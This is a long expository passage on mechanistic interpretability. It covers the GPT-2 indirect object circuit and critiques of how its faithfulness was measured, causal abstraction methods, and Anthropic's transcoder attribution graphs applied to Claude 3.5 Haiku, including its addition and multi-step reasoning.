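The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. Using path patching into the name movers' queries, the vectors a head uses to score the positions it might attend to, they identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. These S-inhibition heads (S for subject) give about half of their attention to the second "John". When the researchers patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to Mary. Tracing the circuit back another step, they found heads that act at the second "John" and detect that the name has already occurred. The table lists all seven classes of heads in the order information flows through them.

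| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Store there which word came before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | The second "John" | Use the previous-token heads to find the word after the first "John", and give the same signal |
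| S-inhibition heads | 4 | The final word | Pick up the signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | The final word | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | The final word | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | The final word | Mostly copy names once the name movers are gone |

According to Wang and colleagues, these 26 heads carry out an algorithm with three steps:

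1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

The duplicate-token heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers roughly correspond to the three steps.

### How the network excludes John

In the second step, the S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the word "John" wherever it occurs, or away from the position where "John" first appeared. To distinguish these possibilities, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the four heads with their output on altered sentences, in which the repeated name, its first position or both were different. These swaps are interchange interventions on a group of heads. The table gives the logit difference after each swap.

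| Name signal | Original position signal | Position signal pointing to Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Pointing to Mary | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The six results are approximately 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one, and t is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the inverted name. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference. When both signals are inverted to indicate Mary, the logit for "John" exceeds the logit for "Mary" by nearly as much as it had originally fallen short.

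The position counts for more than twice as much as the name, so the network mostly excludes a position in the sentence rather than a word. The three-step algorithm doesn't mention position, and although it is still a fair description of the result on these sentences, editing the model would require the more specific version. The position also seems to be relative, because adding words to the start of the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged, at 3.57. Wang and colleagues did not find out how the heads encode it.

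They also did not explain what the MLPs do. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of these together made the model fail the task. The circuit therefore describes how information moves between words, but it needs MLPs whose role in the task nobody had explained.

### Faithfulness, completeness and the backup heads

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three unrelated names, computed separately for each template. This mean ablation removes information that varies between the sentences, such as which name is repeated, but keeps what they share, such as the need for a name to come next. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which they reported as 87% faithfulness. The circuit uses each head only at certain word positions, which make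 up 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

This test's weakness appeared when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now wrote the right name to the output, and one of the two negative name movers began to raise that name's score. The eight backup name movers in the circuit are the strongest of these replacements. Four of them behave much like the name movers, while the others also attend to "John" or prefer it. Wang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't depend on any one of them.

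A faithful circuit can therefore miss parts that the model is able to use. Suppose a model contains two separate copies of a mechanism, either of which is enough. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful, but if someone removes that copy from both the circuit and the model, the circuit stops working and the model carries on. Wang and colleagues turned this into a criterion they call completeness. Let F be the average logit difference, C the circuit and M the model. Then for every set K of heads in the circuit, the gap

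|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. There are far too many sets to try them all. For random sets and for whole classes of heads the gap was small. They then built up sets one head at a time, choosing each so as to make the gap as large as possible, and the gap reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes in no evident pattern, and the researchers left them unexplained.

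The researchers also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers, and found it about as faithful as the full one. It did worse on completeness when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but both circuits failed about equally badly under the targeted search. Including the backup heads had therefore fixed only the gaps that showed up in the more obvious tests.

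The last criterion, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to be needed. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal makes this one matter. All 26 passed, each changing the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, though some changed it by little more.

### How the score depends on the ablation

The 87% figure depends on how the researchers ablated the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices involved in such a test, including whether to remove whole heads or single connections, which values to replace them with, and whether to do so at every word or only at some. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices.

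They then varied the choices for the indirect object circuit. Replacing activations with those from one other sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with an average (mean ablation). Ablating at every word also lowered the scores, while removing connections instead of heads raised them. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular words, so the test that best fits their claim removes all other connections at those words. The circuit's median score on this test was well over 100%, which means that it separates the two names more strongly than the model does. Some other combinations of choices gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit rates the wrong name as more likely.

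The score also depends on whether one averages the logit differences before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both and a score of 100%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 200%, and a score of 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which in their case gives the lower figure. The circuit matches the model on average, but averaging hides many individual sentences on which it does not. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores could span up to 50 percentage points, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

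They argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, without concluding that one ablation is correct. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program rather than trained. At each position it outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are x, and one of its heads uses the input only to get the position. Swapping in activations from another input preserves the position, so the connection from the input to this head seems unnecessary, but setting the activations to zero removes the position and makes the connection seem essential. In GPT-2, zero ablation would test a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, whereas mean ablation takes that decision as given.

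This matters for programs that search for circuits automatically, which researchers often grade by whether they rediscover a circuit people found by hand. Three such programs had seemed to miss parts of the known circuits in two compiled transformers. When Miller and colleagues defined the known circuits with the same kind of ablation the programs used, all three recovered them perfectly.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare circuit search methods across five models and four tasks, including this one. The best circuits came from methods that estimate each connection's effect from gradients and methods that learn which connections to keep. However, the benchmark can't show which ablation is right.

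The indirect object circuit is also becoming less useful for testing AI agents that do interpretability research, because language models have been trained on text about it, and an agent that names the right heads may be reproducing what was in its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads and lists some of the published heads, although it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

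### Sentences that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing the sentences. If the model removes repeated names, it should have trouble when both names occur twice, so they constructed difficult cases by adding a sentence that mentions Mary again. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone whose name the model has to supply. With the added sentence, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. They conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

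The result only partly supports the algorithm. Removing both names would leave it nothing to output, yet the model was still right in about three out of four cases. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated why, using sentences that mention Mary two or three times and John twice before the final blank. The table gives the average logit differences. The last column is for a rebuilt circuit, which they found by path patching on the new sentences.

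| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Original circuit alone | Rebuilt circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit does better than the full model, and its faithfulness score rises to 129% and then 259%. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test. On the original sentences, the only important route into the duplicate-token heads starts at the second "John", so the circuit includes that route and the test ablates the rest. On the new sentences, the full model also detects that Mary is repeated, but the isolated circuit can't, because the test has ablated the route it would need. It can only exclude John, which happens to be correct. They call this effect S2 Hacking, after the second mention of the subject. For example, one S-inhibition head attends about equally to the repeated "Mary" and the repeated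 "John" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit.

When Nainani and colleagues restored the missing routes, the resulting circuits had a faithfulness of between 76% and 80%. These circuits contain the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections, plus 10 more for each additional mention of Mary. The heads that Wang and colleagues found therefore do similar work on sentences that were not used to find them, which is good evidence for the circuit. The three-step algorithm describes the model's behaviour on these sentences less well, because the model detects both repetitions and then has to choose between them, and the algorithm has no step for that choice. Nainani and colleagues traced part of the choice to a previous-token head that favours whichever name comes first in the sentence, and left the rest for later work.

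### Starting from the algorithm

Wang and colleagues found the circuit first and then looked for an algorithm that describes it. A researcher can also start with an algorithm and search the network for its variables. Distributed alignment search does this by learning a rotation of the activations at a chosen layer. The researcher picks a variable and decides how many directions, k, it may occupy. Each training example is an interchange intervention from a source input into a base input. If h is the vector of activations and W the rotation, the network continues from

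h_new = W⁻¹ [W h_base, with its first k entries taken from W h_source]

The algorithm predicts what the network should output after this swap. Gradient descent then adjusts W, but not the network, to make the network's output match the prediction as often as possible. The final score is the interchange intervention accuracy on swaps not used in training.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to also learn how many directions to use, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. The task is to determine whether an amount lies between a lower and an upper price, all given in the prompt. One candidate algorithm computes two yes-or-no variables, whether the amount is at least the lower price and whether it is at most the upper price, and outputs yes if both are true.

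Suppose the base input asks whether 5 dollars lies between 3 and 8, and the source input asks whether 2 dollars lies between 4 and 9. The base answer is yes and the source answer is no. Swapping in the source's first variable, which is false, should change the base answer to no, while swapping in its second, which is true for both inputs, should leave the answer as yes. Directions that stored only the final answer would give no in both cases. Alpaca's behaviour matched this algorithm closely, including with different prompt wordings, whereas an algorithm based on the distance from the midpoint of the two prices fitted much worse. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, distributed alignment search was the best method for locating such variables, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons.

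### Random networks that pass the test

A rotation can only find a variable that lies along straight directions in the activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and networks seem to store some quantities in more complicated ways, which is a reason to allow more flexible maps. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove under five assumptions that if the maps are unrestricted, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it.

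- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them, as is the case for all finite texts.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so the activations always determine the input.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give every variable of the algorithm a place.
- The network solves the task.

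The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Since the activations determine the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input and compute any variable in the algorithm from it. After a swap, the map can compute the algorithm's answer and set the activations so that the network gives that answer. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network only reads out the result. Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are mild. They prove that the second almost surely holds for randomly initialised transformers, if one ignores numerical rounding, and acknowledge that the third can fail in theory.

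They also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. For the indirect object task, they used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm is simpler than the three steps of Wang and colleagues, with a single internal variable that records whether the giver is the first or the second of the two people introduced. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size, whose weights were random. They could also align it, though less accurately, with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. These experiments go further than the proof, which covers only networks that solve the task.

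The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, and one of the experiments supports this. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map matched the model almost perfectly from the start, but the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's performance, as one would expect of a test that measures what the network does. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read this as support for linear maps, but say they can't justify that formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that linear maps can also learn part of the answer themselves. A researcher who allows only linear maps will also miss any variable that the network stores non-linearly. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and researchers had the same unresolved argument about probes, where a complicated probe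 can learn a task that the network itself doesn't perform.

Another reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. The flexible maps worked on sentences outside their training set as long as the names were familiar, but when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, swap accuracy was low. The map had learned facts about particular names rather than a variable that the network uses for names in general. This defence seems more convincing because it doesn't depend on a prior belief about how networks store information. It also fits Geiger and colleagues' emphasis on predicting new inputs. They point out that philosophers faced the same problem long before machine learning did. An early theory held that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states, and critics replied that almost any system would then carry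 out almost any computation. As with networks, the dispute moved on to which maps to allow.

### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation may pass even strict tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to search the possible explanations systematically. They found several different circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, and several ways to interpret a single circuit. Starting from the algorithm didn't help, because different algorithms passed the interchange tests on the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it. The explanation was therefore non-identifiable, the statistical term for a quantity whose value the data can't determine. For the indirect object circuit, this means that good scores don't rule out another circuit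 or algorithm that scores as well.

Sun and Toneva (2026) respond in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* by asking a more modest question, whether two models share an explanation, without first having to identify it. Their method makes variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation unchanged. It then checks whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. If neither is consistently closer, the two models count as equivalent, with a score near 1.

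They first tried this on transformers they had programmed by hand to decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six programs sort the list and two count its entries. Models with the same program scored high against each other. Different sorting programs scored 0.43 against each other on average, and sorting programs scored 0.01 against counting programs. On the indirect object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.73 and 0.92 on average within their own families, but 0.13 across the two. Earlier work by other researchers had likewise found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Two of the Pythia models, however, resembled a GPT-2 model more than expected.

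A researcher could use such a result to explain a small model, such as the 160-million-parameter Pythia, and apply the explanation to a larger one, such as the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. However, the method requires a known circuit to determine which parts it may alter, and it compares representations only up to a linear map. It therefore relies on circuit tests like those that Miller and colleagues criticized, and on the linear assumption that Sutter and colleagues could not justify.

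## Claude 3.5 Haiku: learned features and attribution graphs

The indirect object circuit explains how attention heads move names around a sentence, but not what the MLPs do. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that takes a language model's attention patterns as given and replaces its MLPs with features, which are easier to interpret and which a second network learns from the model's activations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

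### Sparse autoencoders and what they miss

If a network stores more features than it has neurons, as the superposition hypothesis claims, a researcher can't find them all by looking at neurons. Rotating the activation space doesn't solve the problem either, because a rotation of n dimensions gives only n directions. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a larger set of directions. It rewrites an activation vector x as a much longer list of feature values f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from the list:

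f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the features don't reproduce. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and the number of active features. Some versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the largest feature activations. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

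A small example shows why this can work. Suppose two neurons store three features, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three, so it is polysemantic. If only the second feature is present, at strength 2, the activations are (−1, 1.73). An encoder that takes their dot product with each direction gets −1, 2 and −1, which ReLU turns into 0, 2 and 0. The decoder then recovers the original activations. But if the first two features are both present at strength 2, the activations are (1, 1.73), the encoder outputs 1, 1 and 0 after ReLU, and the decoder returns only half of the original vector. The method therefore depends on overlapping features rarely being active together.

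In 2024, Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but Anthropic found features for only about 60% of them. When OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through its autoencoder, the model performed only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. Researchers call what the autoencoders miss "dark matter", because it affects the output but has no interpretation.

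A feature can have a sensible label without being part of a learned mechanism. Researchers often score labels automatically by having a language model predict from the label where the feature will be active. Autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, get scores similar to those for trained transformers. Similarly, Sutter and colleagues used flexible maps to find an algorithm in untrained models. In both cases, a high score is little evidence of a learned mechanism unless a random network scores clearly lower.

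### Replacing the MLPs

An autoencoder describes what the model has stored at one point in the forward pass, but not how the model computed it. Its features usually combine many neurons, each with its own non-linear function, and tracing one feature's effect on another means going through all of them. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed transcoders to address this. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a wider layer in which few features are active at once. These features replace the neurons, so a researcher can calculate one feature's direct effect on another from the weights.

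Ameisen and colleagues extended this to cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Let x_ℓ be the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ the feature values there and ŷ_ℓ the predicted output of the MLP. Then

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec,k→ℓ a_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. As with autoencoders, training penalizes both reconstruction error and active features.

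The connections across layers make explanations shorter, because models often strengthen the same information in one layer after another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produce a path of seven features that all represent Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaces this path with features in the first layer.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token, and its normalized reconstruction error is 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also trained a transcoder with 10 million features on a smaller, 18-layer research model, where an average of 88 features are active per token and the error is 11.5%.

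Ameisen and colleagues build what they call the replacement model by substituting the transcoder's predictions for the output of every MLP. For the 18-layer model, it chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones. The mismatches arise partly because errors in earlier layers of the replacement model carry over into later ones.

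To study one prompt, the researchers therefore correct the errors. For every layer and token, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the predicted one as a constant. They also keep the attention patterns and the residual stream's rescaling factors fixed at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output scores as the original model on that prompt.

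The construction guarantees the exact match, as it did in DePass, which also froze the attention scores. The match is therefore not evidence for the features, since a transcoder with meaningless features would match equally well once the researchers had added its errors back. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges from it further away. At this stage, they have rewritten the forward pass in new units but have not yet explained how the units work together.

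### The attribution graph

With the attention patterns fixed, the features' thresholds are the only non-linear steps left in the local replacement model. The researchers can therefore split the input to each feature into a sum of contributions and draw them as an attribution graph. The nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the likely output tokens and the reconstruction errors. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t has the strength

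A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up all the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The value of t before its threshold is the sum of the edges that lead into it. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace a path back beyond them.

An attribution graph describes a circuit, but only for one prompt, and even a short prompt can give it millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by estimating how much each node influences the output. They take the absolute strengths of the edges and scale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If N is the resulting matrix, then N² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, N³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The influence along paths of every length is

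B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

The researchers then prune the graph, keeping the nodes with the most influence. The table shows how different thresholds affect the graph for a prompt that ends in an unfinished acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
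|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that the researchers can trace back to the input tokens. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so almost two fifths of the influence remained untraced. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was nearly as high, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37.

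Researchers then group the remaining features by hand into labeled supernodes. For example, the 18-layer model completes the test prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter matters for this prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues combine them into one supernode. Their diagram of supernodes amounts to an algorithm for the prompt, in which each word contributes its first letter and later features assemble the letters into "DAG".

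This is the method's weakest connection between levels. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the output a supernode diagram accounts for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that only mark a prompt as mathematical. Wang and colleagues did report a faithfulness score for the indirect object circuit. The support for a supernode diagram comes from the researchers' judgement and from interventions on the original model.

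### How the model adds 36 and 59

The researchers could check their labels most thoroughly on addition. They used prompts like "calc: 36+59=" for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, which makes 10,000 prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku gets all of them right. The researchers plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign on all 10,000 prompts, so they didn't have to guess its meaning from samples of text.

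The graph shows several paths that run in parallel. The table follows two of them, and a third path, of intermediate precision, also contributes.

| Stage | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the numbers | One number is about 30, the other about 59 | One number ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Preparing to add | Add something near 57 | Add something that ends in 9 |
| Lookup | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
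| Sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The answer depends on both paths. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so a close enough estimate of the answer and the correct last digit together determine 95. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers.

The lookup stage is necessary because a feature that reads both numbers directly can only add a separate contribution from each, so its value before the threshold has the form p(a) + q(b). To detect a sum of 5, it must be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3) must both be positive. These have the same total as p(1) + q(3) and p(2) + q(4), so at least one of those is positive too, and the feature is wrongly active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A general feature for the sum 5 therefore needs an intermediate step, which features for particular pairs of digits provide.

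Lindsey and colleagues found the lookup feature for 6 and 9 active in texts with no explicit addition. In one, the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature has the same role in different contexts, which a graph for one prompt can't show.

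The small networks trained on modular addition placed numbers on circles and added angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a similar structure in language models by studying how the models represent numbers. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as roughly high- and low-precision versions of that method. But some important features, such as one for numbers starting with 95, have no description in terms of waves. Ameisen and colleagues add that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

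When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for 95 contained the same parallel paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of one supernode at a time and observed the effect on the others. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the estimate of 92 mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest a last digit of 2. The interventions support the claim that size and last digit follow separate paths, but the algorithm doesn't reliably predict which wrong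 answer the model will give.

The full plots also exposed mistakes in the labels. Working only from text samples, the researchers had mislabeled the lookup feature for 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5. Similar mistakes are harder to find for most other subjects, because their features can't be checked on a small, complete set of inputs.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model an unfinished sentence that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly added "Austin". The graph contains both a route that finds the state first and one that uses a memorized connection between the two cities. In the first, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". In the second, Dallas connects directly to Austin.

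Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital. When the researchers instead suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This resembles an interchange intervention because the inserted features come from a run on another input, but the researchers chose how strongly to activate them. Swapping in places other than US states sometimes needed a much stronger intervention, possibly because those features fit the circuit less well.

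### How much the interventions confirm

Lindsey and colleagues estimate, from their own judgement, that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and they say that even in these, the mechanisms they describe are only a small fraction of what the model does.

The interventions also test less than they seem to. A cross-layer feature affects many layers, so Lindsey and colleagues choose a range of layers and hold the MLP outputs there at values calculated in advance. They also keep the attention patterns fixed. Under these conditions, the set-up determines one feature's direct effects on another within the range. If a graph shows feature A activating B, which activates C, suppressing A weakens B almost automatically, so the real test is whether C and the output change as predicted. The researchers give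 most weight to the output.

Ameisen and colleagues usually chose the range of layers with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often didn't change the answer, so they used negative multiples of the original values. These interventions can show that a group of features pushes the output in the expected direction, but not that the graph estimates the size of the effect correctly.

In a broader test across 20 prompts, they compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the actual effect of removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. In another, they disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the discrepancies grew considerably over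 later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for effects over a few layers than for long chains, although a complete explanation of a forward pass has to cover the whole chain.

### Attention and reconstruction errors

The fixed attention patterns cause the method's most obvious failures. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output. It doesn't show that the model attends to that word because it came after "Aunt", which is the whole mechanism. Earlier methods had explained the same kind of mechanism in the induction heads of the indirect object circuit. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise shows the model copying the letter B but not how it identified 1945 as the right answer.

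Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers developed attributions for attention, which divide a head's attention score among pairs of features. In each pair, one feature belongs to the attending position and the other to the position it attends to. These attributions can show why a head attends to a particular word. Ameisen and colleagues had already pointed out the main drawback, that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

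Reconstruction errors can hide a mechanism completely. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in mixed capital and lowercase letters. Almost all the nodes on the mixed-case words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though a feature's absence can matter. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default and are suppressed by features for familiar names. Explaining why the model invents an answer requires explaining why the features for being unable to answer are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found relevant inactive features like these by comparing prompts about a famous person with prompts about an unknown one.

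### Mechanisms that hold across prompts

An explanation of the whole model would need connections that hold for every prompt. The transcoder's weights between features are the same for every input, but most are hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together and never affect each other. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They reduced it by weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together, but the result depends heavily on those frequencies, and the method handles suppression poorly.

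Looking only at features that are active on addition problems worked better. Most connections among these features made sense. For example, features for numbers ending in 5 received input from lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. This comes closer to an explanation in terms of weights, but it covers one narrow task, and the weights belong to the transcoder rather than the original model.

Another obstacle is that the features are often too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders miss less of the model's activity, but their features are even more specific, so the same mechanism may involve different features on different prompts.

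An Anthropic study from October 2025 suggests that some features are pieces of a larger structure. It examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when a new line will start in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already contains. Each feature covers a range of this count, and together the features lie along a curve in activation space. The curve gives a simpler description than a list of separate features.

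A transcoder can also reproduce an MLP's output through a different mechanism from the MLP's. On the Copenhagen prompt, separate transcoders for each layer show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this reinforcement, so if the model works this way, the graph's shorter explanation is wrong about the mechanism. In a small Boolean network with a known circuit, cross-layer transcoders can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of single steps, and the penalty on active features can encourage this. In Anthropic's toy model of the problem, also from 2025, a transcoder trained on a simple function learns a separate feature for a data point that occurs often enough in training, although the original network has no such part.

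Other groups have since tried the method. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tests it on a small case, and researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published joint replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100 graphics processor would take about 210 hours for the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Google's open model family, and 3,844 hours for the nine-billion-parameter version.

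### Grouping features automatically

According to Lindsey and colleagues, understanding a graph usually takes one to two hours. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping of features into supernodes, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a method that groups features by how they respond to variants of the original prompt. A language model writes four or five variants with the same sentence structure but different names or places.

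In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group units by their role in the computation. They calculate which input tokens activate each unit and which output tokens it makes more or less likely, and an algorithm then groups units that are similar in both respects. They used MLP neurons rather than learned features as the units, and tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B. On questions about state capitals, it recovered groups such as "Texas" and "say Austin".

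Arora and colleagues also had language models describe the groups and compared these descriptions with labels written by people. They scored both by the correlation between a group's actual effects and the effects another model predicted from the text. For effects on the output, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.81 and the human labels 0.65. For the input tokens that activate a group, the two scored almost equally. The researchers still chose the number of groups by hand.

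A simpler method gives a language model the descriptions of individual features and asks it to sort them into supernodes. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, did this with GPT-5 mini on graphs from Gemma-2-2B, costing about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one. They tested it on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The method found a supernode for the right state or country in 97 of the graphs. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer, and strengthening them raised it.

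The resulting groups also did at least as well as groups made by people in automatic tests of interpretability. In one test, a language model had to pick out the member of a supernode from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 81% of the time for automatic groups of a similar size to the human ones, and 67% for the human groups. This comparison may favour the automatic method, because both the method and the test rely on feature descriptions. People also consider a feature's connections and position in the graph, which the method ignores.

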